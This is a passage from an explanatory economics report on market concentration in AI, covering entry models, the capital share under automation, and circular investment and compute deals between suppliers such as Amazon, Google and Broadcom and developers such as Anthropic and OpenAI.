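The four companies have paid for this largely out of their existing businesses. According to the Turkish article *Yapay zekâ için servet harcadılar! 9 ayda 497 milyar dolarlık yatırım*, their capital spending in the first nine months of 2026 was $496.7 billion, and their operations generated $498 billion in cash. A year earlier the figures were $257.4 billion and $401.7 billion, so the surplus has shrunk from $144 billion to just over $1 billion. Alphabet (Google's parent company) and Meta bought back none of their own shares in those nine months, after spending more than $66 billion on buybacks in the same period of 2025. A newcomer has no advertising or cloud profits to redirect. But even these four companies will need to use reserves or outside money if their spending keeps growing faster than their cash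 flow.

### How many firms a market can hold

A simple model shows how a fixed cost limits the number of firms even if anyone is free to enter. Suppose the price of a service is P = 100 − Q, where Q is the total quantity sold. Each firm pays a fixed cost F plus 10 per unit, and chooses how much to sell, taking the others' sales as given.

With n firms in the market, each does best by selling 90/(n + 1) units. The price then exceeds the marginal cost by the same amount, 90/(n + 1), so each firm earns (90/(n + 1))² before it pays the fixed cost. Firms keep entering as long as this is at least F. The number that can survive is therefore

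n = 90/√F − 1, rounded down.

| Fixed cost F | Surviving firms | Price | HHI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 8 | 20 | 1,250 |
| 400 | 3 | 32.50 | 3,333 |
| 900 | 2 | 40 | 5,000 |

A ninefold rise in the fixed cost reduces the market from eight firms to two and doubles the price, even though the cost of supplying each unit stays the same. This happens without collusion or any effort to keep newcomers out. Even high profits don't always attract entry. When the fixed cost, F, is 400, each of the three firms makes a profit of about 106. A fourth firm would reduce each firm's earnings before the fixed cost to 18² = 324, which is less than 400, so it stays out to avoid a loss.

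The result depends on how firms compete. In this model, they limit output enough to keep the price above marginal cost. If they sold identical products and undercut each other, the price would fall to the marginal cost of 10 and none could recover any of its fixed cost. Korinek and Vipra thought in September 2024 that the market for AI models was close to this kind of price competition, since developers' prices barely covered the cost of running their models.

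Fierce price competition can therefore be a step toward concentration. Companies accept losses because each hopes to be among the survivors. Korinek and Vipra compare this with the digital platforms of the early 2000s, which lost money for years before a few came to dominate. They think the rising cost of frontier models helped push three smaller developers (Inflection AI, Adept and Character.ai) into deals with Microsoft, Amazon and Google in 2024. Microsoft hired Inflection's co-founders and most of its staff and paid the company $650 million for a licence.

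### When firms compete by raising the fixed cost

Market growth should make room for more firms. If customers in the example buy S times as much at every price, 90√(S/F) − 1 firms survive. With F still at 100, quadrupling the market raises the number from 8 to 17.

The economist John Sutton argued in the early 1990s that this need not happen if firms choose their own fixed costs. When customers care about quality, and quality comes from spending on research or advertising, a larger market makes it worthwhile for each firm to spend more. Fixed costs then grow with the market. If the market and F both quadruple, the formula gives eight firms again.

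A contest model simpler than Sutton's shows why firms might do this. Customers spend a total of S. Each firm's share is proportional to its development spending raised to a power r, and there are no other costs. If r is 1.5, a firm that spends twice as much as a rival gets about 2.8 times as much business. With n identical firms, each ends up spending r × S × (n − 1)/n² and receives S/n in revenue. With r still at 1.5, three firms would each spend and receive a third of S, so they would break even. Four firms would each spend 28 percent of S and receive 25 percent, so at least one would have to leave.

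Market size, S, cancels out because it appears in both the spending and the earnings. Firms can break even only if the number of firms, n, is no more than r/(r − 1), however large the market becomes. That limit is 3 firms if r is 1.5, 5 if it is 1.25 and 11 if it is 1.1. There is no limit if r is 1 or less, so Sutton's point applies only where spending more on development wins a disproportionate amount of business.

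This seems a reasonable description of part of the AI market. Researchers have found scaling laws, which let them predict how a model's performance improves with training compute. Korinek and Vipra point out that these laws make large investments less uncertain. A programmer who can switch easily between similar products has good reason to pick the better one. But a business sorting customer emails may be content with a cheap model, and some developers specialise in models small enough for a laptop or phone. For those customers, r may well be below 1.

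Korinek and Vipra leave open whether fixed costs or expected profits will grow faster. Rising fixed costs reduce the number of developers that a market of a given size can support, while more capable models enlarge the market. Investment also can't keep growing at its present rate, because no industry can outgrow the economy indefinitely. Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that investment in AI chips and data centres was approaching $1 trillion a year, about 3 percent of US GDP. If fixed costs level off while the market keeps growing, the market may again support more developers.

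### How one model helps pay for the next

Economies of scale favour companies that are already large. Feedback can increase their advantage if success with one model helps them build a better one. The evidence is strong for some kinds of feedback and thin for others.

The best evidence of compounding returns is for revenue. Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026, Epoch AI reports, and its spending on compute reportedly rose from about $3 billion in that quarter to about $6 billion in the next. In April, it signed contracts with Amazon and Google for several more gigawatts of compute and began renting from CoreWeave. Revenue pays for some of this and helps the company raise the rest from investors. Scaling laws suggest that the extra compute will produce better models, which should bring in more customers.

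The same loop also let a follower catch up, because it strengthens whichever company is winning customers now, not necessarily the one that won them last year. OpenAI had more revenue and compute, but Anthropic's compute spending has been growing faster.

User data is a weaker source of advantage. More users produce more conversations, which a developer can use to improve its model and attract still more users. Korinek and Vipra consider this feedback real but say user data is not the main source of quality improvements. They also cite work by the economist Joshua Gans showing that learning from data can favour the company that is behind, if each additional batch of data improves a model sufficiently less than the last. In *Is market power in AI inevitable?*, Gans separates the market for training data from the market for the data customers feed into a model, so a company could dominate one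 without dominating the other.

*The Economics of Digital Intelligence Capital* (2026) models the same feedback. In its simulation, a market with several competitors tips into monopoly at a certain strength of the data loop. Tipping is therefore possible under the model's assumptions, but no one has measured whether the real market is above or below that strength.

Developers can also reduce their need for human data by having a model generate its own training material or practise against itself. As Korinek and Vipra note, this effectively replaces data with compute. This helps a developer without a search engine or a social network, but only if it can get the chips. Early entrants may have kept one advantage in ordinary data, since many publishers have blocked the crawlers that collect it. Korinek and Vipra cite a finding that 79 percent of American news sites blocked OpenAI's crawlers.

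Hiring also reinforces an existing lead. Researchers want to work where they have enough compute for ambitious experiments and where other good researchers already are, so a new developer often has to pay extra to hire people away from the leaders. The share of new AI PhDs who went into industry rose from 21 percent in 2004 to 73 percent in 2022, which leaves fewer people at universities to train new researchers.

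AI-assisted research could have the largest effect, but it has the least direct evidence. Korinek and Vipra call it an intelligence feedback loop. If a developer has a better model in-house than its competitors can get, its researchers may work faster and build a still better model. Its lead then grows, unless further progress gets harder too quickly. In the extreme case, the model improves itself without human input and its owner moves far ahead of all competitors.

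Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic earns about $14 million of revenue per employee and OpenAI about $6.5 million, more than any technology company in the Forbes Global 2000, a ranking of the world's largest public companies. Epoch says this could reflect productivity gains from AI, but companies whose sales are growing faster than they can hire would have high figures anyway. Faster research also doesn't necessarily increase a developer's lead. A developer that sells its best coding model to the public speeds up its rivals' engineers as well as its own, so it can widen the gap only with what it holds back.

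### How chance concentrates capital

Capital can concentrate even without economies of scale or feedback. In a simple model, many firms start at the same size, and each year every firm grows or shrinks by a random percentage that is independent of its size, its past and the other firms. The logarithm of a firm's annual growth factor has a standard deviation of 0.3, so in a typical year about two thirds of the firms have growth factors between 26 percent below and 35 percent above the median.

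After t years the firms' sizes follow a lognormal distribution, which means that the logarithms of their sizes form a bell curve. The standard deviation of that curve is 0.3√t. The share of all capital held by the largest 1 percent of firms is then

share = Φ(0.3√t − 2.326).

Here Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x, and such a variable has a 1 percent chance of exceeding 2.326.

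| Years | Share of the largest 1 percent |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1% |
| 10 | 8% |
| 50 | 42% |
| 100 | 75% |

All firms in this model are equally skilled. Their yearly gains and losses compound, so the few firms with an unusually long run of good years become enormous, while a firm with an equally long run of bad years can lose only what it had. The average growth rate doesn't affect each firm's share of the total.

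Capital concentrates sooner in a more volatile industry. The concentration depends on the deviation multiplied by the square root of time, so raising the deviation from 0.3 to 0.9 cuts the time needed to a ninth. The largest 1 percent of firms would then hold three quarters of the capital after about 11 years instead of a century. The formula needs very many firms to be accurate, so it can't predict the shares of a handful of frontier developers. It is more useful as a warning against treating a large share as proof of skill or misconduct.

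Entry and exit can stop concentration from rising. Suppose that 5 percent of firms, chosen at random, close each year and the same number of new firms replace them. In a continuous-time version of the model, the share held by the largest 1 percent settles at about 19 percent if newcomers are of average size, and at about 37 percent if they start at half that size. A market where newcomers start small, or where large firms never fail, therefore ends up much more concentrated.

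A tax that takes the same percentage of every firm's capital doesn't change their shares, but one with higher rates for larger holdings slows the largest firms' growth and can limit their share. A 30 percent tax on profits that also refunded 30 percent of losses would reduce the standard deviation of yearly returns from 0.3 to about 0.21. Concentration would still rise, but about half as fast.

Economists use the same reasoning to study personal fortunes. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026) builds on work by Moll, Rachel and Restrepo. In that work, random growth determines inequality at the very top, and automation widens the gap between the return on wealth and the rate of economic growth.

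### How much of income goes to capital

Concentrated ownership has a large effect on incomes only if the assets owned earn a large share of total income. Two private firms produce 60 to 80 percent of America's carrots, but this adds almost nothing to inequality. Trammell and Patel use this example in *Capital in the 22nd Century* to explain why the capital share, the part of national income that goes to owners of productive assets rather than to workers, matters. In developed countries it has historically been between 20 and 40 percent.

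The economist Thomas Piketty argued in 2013 that because rich people save more and get better returns, inequality tends to rise indefinitely unless governments redistribute heavily or a shock such as a war destroys fortunes. Trammell and Patel, who revisit his argument in their essay, think he was wrong about the past. As owners accumulated more capital, each additional machine earned less, just as a third hammer is of little use to someone with two hands. Workers, meanwhile, became more valuable because they had more equipment to work with. This limited how much accumulation could increase income inequality.

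How a growing stock of capital affects capital's share of income depends on how easily capital can replace labour, which economists measure by the elasticity of substitution. If wages rise by 10 percent relative to the cost of equipment and firms respond by using 20 percent more equipment per worker, the elasticity is 2. In a standard model where capital starts with a third of income, doubling capital per worker lowers that share to 20 percent if the elasticity is 0.5 and raises it to 41 percent if the elasticity is 2. The share does not change if the elasticity is exactly 1.

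Most estimates of the elasticity of substitution between capital and labor are below 1. Trammell and Patel cite a review of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies that supports this for the United States. In *A note on Piketty and diminishing returns to capital* (2014), Rognlie had already objected that realistic diminishing returns would reduce the return on capital, and that Piketty assumed a much higher elasticity than standard estimates imply.

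With full automation, robots could build, run and repair other robots, so an extra robot would remain useful without an extra worker. Trammell and Patel argue that capital's share of income would then approach 100 percent, so the distribution of wealth would determine that of income. Wealth is distributed much more unequally than income. The Gini coefficient, which runs from 0 for complete equality to 1 when one person has everything, is 0.42 for American incomes before redistribution and 0.75 for wealth. For publicly traded shares, it appears to be well over 0.9.

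Differences in saving and returns could then widen the gap each year. The essay emphasizes young private companies, where founders, early employees and large investors own most of the growth and small savers mostly cannot buy in. Private firms' share of American corporate capital rose from 8 percent in 2000 to 19 percent by the time of the essay. New founders now displace some old fortunes, but this would stop if AI systems did the founders' work and existing owners held those systems.

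Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, accepts that easier substitution of machines for people could raise capital's share of income, perhaps to 60 or 70 percent, but disputes the inference that it would reach 100 percent. That would require either that machines replace people perfectly in every task or that capital grow without limit. For capital to grow without limit, its return would have to stay forever above what savers demand, however much capital already exists.

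Obsolescence makes this condition hard to meet. An AI chip loses value mainly because next year's chip is better. If equipment loses 30 percent of its value a year and savers want another 3 percent for waiting, a new machine has to earn 33 percent a year to be worth buying. The rapid progress that lets machines replace workers also raises the return machines have to earn. Albrecht allows that robots might make new capital cheaper to produce, which would have the opposite effect, but says this effect would have to be the stronger one at every level of capital.

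They also disagree about taxes. Trammell and Patel favour a steep, internationally coordinated tax on capital, though they expect it to slow growth. Albrecht argues that people would save less until their after-tax return rose back to the level they require. Workers would then have less equipment and earn lower wages. International coordination would stop owners moving their capital abroad, but it could not make them save. His objection is strongest during a long transition in which most people still live on wages.

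Recent data cannot settle the argument. *Resolving the automation paradox* (2026) reports that the share of American income going to workers fell from 67.8 percent in 1987 to 58.4 percent in 2019, before current AI systems existed. Its model implies that further automation would raise average wages even as workers' share fell. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* notes that Rognlie attributed much of the measured rise in capital's share to housing and markups rather than productive capital.

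There is reason to worry about concentrated AI capital even short of the extreme outcome. If capital's share of income rose from a third to two thirds, as it might in Albrecht's intermediate scenario, the same inequality in ownership would affect people's incomes about twice as much.

### Falling prices, open models and new leaders

Competition among developers has been intense enough to cast doubt on simple predictions of monopoly. In September 2023, Korinek and Vipra described OpenAI's GPT-4 as having a clear technological lead. A year later, 14 companies had models that outperformed the original GPT-4 on a popular ranking based on users' votes. Users would choose the top model over the second only about 52 percent of the time, and over the fifth about 57 percent of the time.

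The lead also changed hands. Anthropic briefly held first place in March 2024. Google DeepMind overtook OpenAI that summer, but OpenAI released an update within a week and regained first place. xAI reached third place only 17 months after its founding. This ranking is old and measured preferences in conversation more than ability at long tasks. Epoch AI judged that, by May 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic were ahead of Google DeepMind in agentic coding, in which a model programs largely by itself. Google was still in contention, and Meta was spending heavily to catch up.

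Meanwhile, prices for a fixed level of capability fell sharply. OpenAI cut the cost of generating a given amount of text by 92 percent within 18 months of GPT-4's release, while its models improved, so a developer that stops improving its models can soon charge little for them.

Open-weight models add to this pressure. Epoch AI wrote in May 2026 that models such as DeepSeek's were not too far behind in quality and that demand for them might be surging. If an open-weight model matches a closed one after six months, a developer that spent $5 billion on the closed model would have to earn more than $800 million a month to recover that money before customers can get something similar from any company with the chips to run it. After that, the developer can still charge for convenience, reliability and integration with other products, and some customers will stay out of habit.

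A short lead makes monopoly profits harder to keep, but it also makes the fixed cost harder to recover. Few companies can repeatedly spend billions on an advantage that lasts months. Open-weight developers face a related problem, since wide use of a model does not necessarily fund the next one. China's six leading AI firms, several of which release open-weight models, earn about 10 percent as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined, according to Epoch AI.

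### Does competition among models spread compute?

Falling prices and new competitors have not spread out the ownership of AI chips. The five largest owners' share of compute rose while the number of capable developers grew. This does not prove that competition caused the rise, but it may have contributed, because new developers and firms that run open-weight models tend to increase demand for those owners' compute.

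Competition between developers can raise the income of the companies that rent them compute. Epoch AI considers OpenAI and Anthropic the most likely cause of the compute shortage in early 2026 and of a roughly 30 percent increase in the hourly price of AI chips. Cheaper models may have a similar effect if people respond by using more of them, a pattern called the Jevons paradox. *The Economics of Digital Intelligence Capital* simulates firms that start out different but all respond to the same price signal by moving to more complex systems that use more compute. This result follows largely from the assumption that every firm maximises profit, and real customers may decide that a cheap model is good enough.

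Rivalry has created some new owners. xAI built its own data centres to compete with OpenAI, and Korinek and Vipra pointed to its rapid rise as evidence that anyone with enough money could enter the market. xAI rents Colossus 1 and part of a second data centre to Anthropic for up to $15 billion a year. Another new owner, CoreWeave, grew by renting chips to developers. Because companies like these need enormous amounts of capital, competition is more likely to add a few large owners than many small ones.

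Anthropic illustrates why a successful developer might rent data centres instead of building them. OpenAI, a rival, estimated in an internal memo that Anthropic had 1.4 gigawatts of data-centre capacity at the end of 2025. Building that much capacity at $38 billion per gigawatt would cost about $53 billion, at least three and a half times what Anthropic spent on compute that year.

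## Investment and supply deals between AI companies

A developer can rent data centres that it could not afford to build, and their owner often provides some of the money for the rent. This is circular financing, in which a supplier invests in a customer that spends the money on the supplier's products. It usually creates a cross-holding, in which the supplier owns part of a company that it supplies and may also compete with. Amazon and Google, for example, supply Anthropic with compute and compete with its Claude models. Together they held 28 percent of Anthropic when it listed its shares on 19 November 2026, according to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today’s IPO*.

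### How a deal works

A typical deal starts with a developer that needs more compute than its revenue will pay for. A cloud or chip company buys shares in the developer, or lends it money through convertible notes, which the lender can exchange for shares. The investor usually pays part of the sum at once and makes the rest depend on targets for revenue or installed capacity. In return, the developer commits to spending a much larger sum on the investor's cloud service or chips over several years. The investor counts those payments as revenue and keeps the shares. Sometimes it also gets the right to use the developer's models or sell them to its customers.

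Suppose a chip company invests $10 billion in a developer, which spends it all on the company's chips. The chip company gets its $10 billion back and is out only the $4 billion it spent making the chips. It reports $10 billion of revenue and $6 billion of gross profit, and it lists its shares in the developer as an asset. In effect, it has swapped chips for shares, which is a good trade if the shares keep their value. If the developer fails, the chip company has given away $4 billion worth of chips at cost, and its reported revenue was poor evidence of what customers would pay with their own money.

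### Following the money from Amazon to Anthropic

Amazon invested $8 billion in Anthropic from 2023 to 2025. In April 2026 it agreed to invest $5 billion immediately and up to $20 billion more if Anthropic reached commercial milestones. The Decoder's *Amazon pours $33B into Anthropic* reports that Anthropic promised in return to spend more than $100 billion on Amazon's cloud over ten years, for up to five gigawatts of capacity. Much of that capacity will use Amazon's own Trainium chips.

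Anthropic's stock market filing later put the minimum at $110 billion through April 2036. Mint's *Why Anthropic could owe Amazon $110 b* explains that Anthropic must pay any shortfall and can cancel only if Amazon commits a material breach. Amazon will also lend Anthropic up to $15 billion in instalments of $5 billion. According to capefearadvisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, this credit becomes available as Amazon delivers the compute, so Anthropic could borrow from Amazon at about the time it has to start paying Amazon for new capacity.

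Reports differ on how much Amazon has paid. Mint gives $13 billion, citing Anthropic's filing, while EconoTimes' *Anthropic S-1 Shows Google’s $10 Billion Option* (2026) gives $18 billion, citing Amazon's quarterly report. The $5 billion difference matches the size of one payment, so the filings may have different cut-off dates.

Even $18 billion would cover only about 16 percent of the $110 billion minimum. If Amazon invested the full $33 billion and lent the full $15 billion, its money would cover 44 percent. Anthropic has to get the rest from customers and other investors, so most of the promised spending is not Amazon's own money coming back. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic had revenue of $16.3 billion and spent $8.95 billion on compute from all its suppliers, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*.

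Amazon also earns a fee when its cloud customers buy Claude through their Amazon accounts. Sales through Amazon, Google and Microsoft made up about 44 percent of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026, up from 11 percent in 2023.

On paper, Amazon has made far more on its shares than it invested. Its 14.6 percent stake was worth about $161 billion at the listing price. Its remaining convertible notes could raise the stake to 23.6 percent, but Amazon can convert them only while it holds 12 percent or less, and it chose not to waive that condition for the listing. Mint describes the 12 percent as a cap on the stake, which doesn't match the stake reported in the final prospectus.

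Amazon holds Class N shares in Anthropic, which Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes as non-voting stock held mainly by "strategic business partners". Amazon also has no seat on the board. Anthropic's co-founders control 50.1 percent of the votes on most matters through a company they set up, and a separate trust chooses a majority of the directors. Amazon therefore does not control Anthropic, though Anthropic has to buy from it for a decade.

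### Who has invested in whom

Microsoft had put about $13.8 billion into OpenAI by October 2025, when it held about 27 percent of the company. HotHardware's *Microsoft Reduces OpenAI Dependency With In-House Frontier Models* reports that at the same time OpenAI committed to buying $250 billion of services from Azure, Microsoft's cloud, and that Microsoft kept the right to use OpenAI's technology until 2032. Microsoft's stake has probably shrunk since, because OpenAI raised more money in February 2026 and Microsoft did not take part.

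This investment has already brought Microsoft a lot of business. Microsoft booked $24.1 billion in revenue from OpenAI in the year to June 2026, according to *Microsoft (NASDAQ: MSFT) Books $24.1 Billion From OpenAI* (Prior, 2026). OpenAI still owed $6 billion of that when the year ended. *Bigger than Bing or Xbox* (Bishop, 2026) reports that Microsoft's revenue from OpenAI was another $10 billion in the following quarter, about 11 percent of Microsoft's total revenue. That $10 billion equals nearly 75 percent of everything Microsoft had invested in OpenAI by October 2025, although serving OpenAI also costs Microsoft money.

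The amount announced for an investment can differ from the amount paid, as with Nvidia's investment in OpenAI. The companies had signed a letter of intent for up to $100 billion. In early February 2026, Nvidia's chief executive said this figure was "never a commitment", and a news outlet reported that Nvidia was close to investing about $20 billion. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026) found 31 documents from that month about the investment, which give different amounts. Later in February, OpenAI announced a funding round that included $30 billion from Nvidia.

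A New York Times report, republished as DT Next's *Amazon Plans to Invest Up to $25 Billion in Anthropic*, says that Amazon put $50 billion into OpenAI's $110 billion round and that OpenAI would spend more than $100 billion on Amazon's services. Windows Central's *Microsoft watched OpenAI collect 110 billion dollars* gives $30 billion for Amazon and $50 billion for SoftBank, but it seems to have swapped the two. Amazon therefore finances both of the leading independent developers, OpenAI and Anthropic.

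Google promised Anthropic $10 billion in cash in April 2026 and another $30 billion if Anthropic met performance targets, according to News Ghana's *Google Commits Up to US$40 Billion in Anthropic* (2026). By the time Anthropic listed its shares, Google had paid in about $23 billion, and it bought $10 billion more in shares at the listing price in a private sale. Six other companies bought shares in the same sale. Financial Express' *Who are Anthropic’s anchor investors?* lists Nvidia at $10 billion, AMD at $2.5 billion, Broadcom, Micron and Microsoft at $1 billion each, and TSMC at $500 million. Anthropic's shareholders now include large suppliers at nearly every layer of the AI stack, from chip manufacturing and memory to cloud services.

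Microsoft agreed in November 2025 to invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic, and Anthropic committed to buying $30 billion of Azure capacity, according to Insider.gr's *Η Amazon επενδύει επιπλέον 25 δισ. δολ. στην Anthropic για υποδομές ΑΙ*. Nvidia invested in xAI in January 2026, a month before SpaceX bought it.

| Investor and developer | Money invested or promised | Known stake | What the developer buys |
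|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, OpenAI | About $13.8 billion invested by October 2025 | About 27% (October 2025) | $250 billion of Azure, committed October 2025 |
| Nvidia, OpenAI | $30 billion announced, February 2026 | Not reported | Nvidia chips |
| Amazon, OpenAI | Up to $50 billion announced, February 2026 | Not reported | Over $100 billion of Amazon services, committed |
| Amazon, Anthropic | About $18 billion invested by late 2026 | 14.6% (November 2026) | At least $110 billion, May 2026 to April 2036 |
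| Google, Anthropic | About $33 billion, including $10 billion at the listing | 13.4% (November 2026) | At least $121.3 billion, April 2026 to July 2033 |
| Microsoft, Anthropic | Up to $5 billion promised, November 2025; $1 billion at the listing | Not reported | $30 billion of Azure, committed November 2025 |
| Nvidia, Anthropic | $10 billion at the listing, November 2026 | Not reported | Nvidia chips |
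| Nvidia, xAI | Part of a $20 billion round, January 2026 | Not reported | Nvidia chips for the Colossus data centre |

### When the supplier lends as well

Broadcom, which produces Google's TPUs, bought few shares but has taken on a much larger risk as a lender. Under a March 2026 deal, Anthropic can pay up to $42 billion of its chip rent in convertible notes instead of cash. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, explains that the interest is added to the debt instead of being paid in cash, so $1 billion of notes would grow to about $1.54 billion in five years.

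The terms get worse for Anthropic if its business does badly. UA.News' *Anthropic discloses $895.4 billion in data center commitments* reports that if Anthropic misses certain revenue conditions, the interest rate rises to 13 percent and Broadcom can convert the notes at 85 percent of the market price. If Broadcom converted, it would get about $1.18 of shares for each dollar of debt, and Anthropic would give up a larger stake to a supplier at a time when its share price was likely to be low.

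Broadcom also guarantees part of a $63 billion lease that Anthropic announced in October. Three banks and the investment firm Blackstone are financing a new company that will buy Broadcom equipment and lease it to Anthropic. If Anthropic stops paying, Broadcom pays the difference between 72.5 percent of the outstanding amount and whatever the equipment sells for. For example, if $10 billion were outstanding and the equipment sold for $4 billion, Broadcom would pay $3.25 billion and the lenders would lose $2.75 billion. In the worst case, Broadcom could owe about $43 billion.

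### What Cen and colleagues found when they mapped the industry

News about single deals makes it hard to see how they fit together, so Cen and colleagues tried to map the whole network of deals in November 2026. They started from 36 organisations that provide large models, including OpenAI, Nvidia, Alibaba and Mistral. For each organisation and each month since November 2022, a program searched Google for words such as "partnership", "investment" and "acquisition" and collected more than 13,000 documents in total, mostly news articles, press releases and company blogs. A language model then read each document twice and recorded which organisations dealt with each other and how.

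This produced about 9,700 organisations. Cen and colleagues then removed relationships that had ended, cases of plain rivalry, and organisations that appeared fewer than three times. That left 4,520 organisations and 37,472 links. A link is one kind of relationship between two organisations in one month, so an investment that reporters mention in ten different months counts as ten links.

Cen and colleagues checked the language model's work by comparing 50 randomly chosen relationships with their sources. They confirmed the title, both names, the type and the status in 45 cases. In four others they could not check the source, for example because the page no longer existed, and in one the model had marked an established relationship as proposed. One error in the 46 relationships they could check is a good result, but the sample is so small that the true error rate could be around one in ten.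 The check also doesn't cover deals the search missed or exaggeration in press releases.

Google has the most links, followed by Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic, but OpenAI comes first when links to well-connected organisations count for more. Nvidia reaches the most organisations within two steps down the supply chain. TSMC ranks first for how far upstream it sits, with government agencies and business customers near the bottom.

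Among companies in the network, the best-connected tenth account for 80 percent of the connections. Cen and colleagues also calculate an HHI from each company's share of the links. On the 10,000-point scale, it is 200 for the whole network, 360 for models and 540 for compute and hardware. These scores are not comparable to the 1,800 threshold that US agencies use for a highly concentrated market. The agencies measure market shares, whereas Cen and colleagues count deals, so a small trial project counts as much as a $100 billion contract.

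Some of the inequality comes from the search method. If 36 companies each had 100 partners, and those partners had no other links, the best-connected tenth of the whole network would have 55 percent of the connections, even though the 36 had the same number each. The actual figure of 80 percent suggests more inequality than that, but the search would have produced a lopsided network in almost any industry.

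Cen and colleagues conclude that concentration is rising, but their measures only partly support this. Since the end of 2023, the Gini coefficient and the share of links held by the best-connected tenth of companies have both risen. Cen and colleagues also treat a rise in the inverse of the HHI as evidence of concentration, but the inverse is the equivalent number of equal-sized companies, so a rise means that links are spread over more companies. All three measures can rise together if many small companies joined while the middle-sized ones fell behind the leaders.

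To look for chokepoints, Cen and colleagues used an algorithm that sorts organisations into groups with many shared partners. One group contains OpenAI, Microsoft, AMD, Oracle and SoftBank, and another contains Anthropic, Amazon and several US federal agencies. They then counted each organisation's partners outside its own group. Google has 574, OpenAI 496 and Microsoft 459. For compute and hardware alone, Nvidia has the most, with 165, and AMD is second with 48.

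However, a company's number of partners does not always reflect how hard it is to replace. TSMC has only 27 partners outside its group in the compute network. ASML has a monopoly on the most advanced lithography machines but is not in the top ten, because it sells to only a few chipmakers. The count is better for identifying companies whose failure would directly disrupt many others than for identifying companies without a substitute.

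The map is most useful for finding loops that run through several companies. Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi. G42 was a founding partner of the investment firm MGX, which invested in OpenAI, and OpenAI committed to buying $250 billion of services from Microsoft. Bad news about OpenAI could therefore affect Microsoft as a supplier, as a shareholder and through G42. The same dollars did not necessarily travel all the way round, since each company had other sources of money.

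Coverage is also incomplete. The sources are mostly in English, the searches were run from San Francisco, and private contracts are missing. About 80 percent of the links are each supported by only one document. Chinese suppliers and companies far from the big model developers are therefore probably more connected than the data suggests.

### Owning part of a competitor

A non-voting stake can still weaken competition, because the owner gains less from taking business from the other company. Suppose a business customer is worth $100 in profit to the developer that serves it. If Google wins that customer from Anthropic, it gains $100 but loses $13.40 through its 13.4 percent stake. If it also loses $20 of profit on compute that Anthropic no longer rents, its gain drops to $66.60. Google still profits from winning the customer, but less than a rival with no stake would. The minimum-spending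 clause reduces the second loss, since Anthropic owes Google a fixed sum whether or not it uses the compute.

The Russian article *IPO Anthropic обнажило финансовую зависимость технологических гигантов друг от друга* (2026), which relays an analysis by Lee Hepner of BIG, describes the same weakening of price competition. It adds that such ties do not prove that the companies deliberately avoid competing, since shared incentives would be enough to weaken price competition.

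In its prospectus, Anthropic warns investors that the arrangement creates conflicts of interest that are "difficult to fully anticipate or mitigate". The cloud companies that resell Claude can see its prices and commercial terms, and they might learn things that help their own models. They might also give scarce compute first to themselves or to other customers, "including competitors in which they have invested". Amazon, for example, has invested in OpenAI.

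### Refusing to supply a rival

Favouring one customer over another can become foreclosure if the disfavoured customer is also the supplier's rival. A supplier that refuses to sell to a rival loses that rival's business, so refusing is profitable only if enough of the rival's customers switch to the supplier. Suppose OpenAI earns $10 a month from each person who uses its models through an independent coding tool, and $30 from each person who uses OpenAI's own tool. Cutting off the independent tool would be profitable if more than a third of its users switched to OpenAI's.

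OpenAI faced a decision like this when SpaceX, which already owned the former xAI, bought the code editor Cursor, making an OpenAI customer part of a rival. In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it intended to end Cursor's access to its models and proposed 12 November as the date. OpenAI sells its own coding tool, Codex, so it could hope to win some of Cursor's users. It may also have acted defensively, because a rival that buys access to a developer's models can study how they behave and what customers use them for.

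How much this hurts Cursor depends on the alternatives. Anthropic's models are also strong at coding, so Cursor would lose a good supplier but still have a product. The damage would be far greater if every leading developer took the same view of SpaceX, and they could do so without consulting each other. SpaceX could also steer Cursor's users towards its own models, leaving other developers with fewer ways to reach programmers.

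Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face, which The Next Web reported in September 2026 at $12.93 billion, raises a concern about access. Hugging Face runs a platform where developers publish and download models, including models that run on chips from Nvidia's competitors. Cen and colleagues rank it close behind the hyperscalers and Nvidia by the number of organisations it supplies directly or through one intermediary. Nvidia promised to leave the platform open. It could keep that promise and still make models that suit its own chips easier to find or faster to run. Customers might never notice, so this way of disadvantaging competitors would be harder to detect than a refusal to supply.

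The same issue can arise with data. In June 2025 Meta paid $14.3 billion for 49 percent of Scale AI, which was also preparing training data for Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. Those customers then had a supplier that was nearly half owned by a competitor.

### Why the companies make these deals

Developers say they need the compute. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, attributed the April deal with Amazon to rapidly growing demand, and Anthropic told investors that it doesn't have enough compute to meet customer demand. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, said that Anthropic's ten-year commitment reflected progress on Amazon's Trainium chip. A large user gives Amazon a reason to keep developing the chip and helps it persuade other customers to try it.

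Jassy also told shareholders that Amazon was not spending $200 billion on capital equipment in 2026 "on a hunch", since customers such as OpenAI had already made commitments. His reasoning is only partly convincing, because Amazon had promised OpenAI up to half as much money as OpenAI had promised to spend. Broadcom may have less choice about funding its customers. Gil Luria, an analyst at D.A. Davidson, believes it has to help them finance its chips because Nvidia does the same.

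On the most favourable reading, these deals fund competition. A new developer can't pay for billions of dollars' worth of compute out of its own revenue, and ordinary banks may not want to lend against chips that lose value quickly. Cloud companies understand the technology and can accept payment in shares. Without their money, Google might have fewer serious competitors in AI models, and Nvidia would have fewer competitors in chips.

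The developers have also become less dependent on any one investor. Microsoft was the exclusive provider of OpenAI's models to other businesses until April 2026, and OpenAI now has contracts with Amazon, Oracle, Google and CoreWeave. Microsoft has released seven models of its own. Anthropic uses chips from Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD, which gives it some bargaining power over each of them.

This argument is strong for OpenAI and Anthropic and weaker for other developers. The investors choose which developers to fund, and they have mostly chosen these two. A developer without such a deal has to rent whatever capacity is left after those two have reserved hundreds of billions of dollars' worth. The deals may therefore increase competition among models, while the group of companies that can take part stays small.

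### What a bust would do

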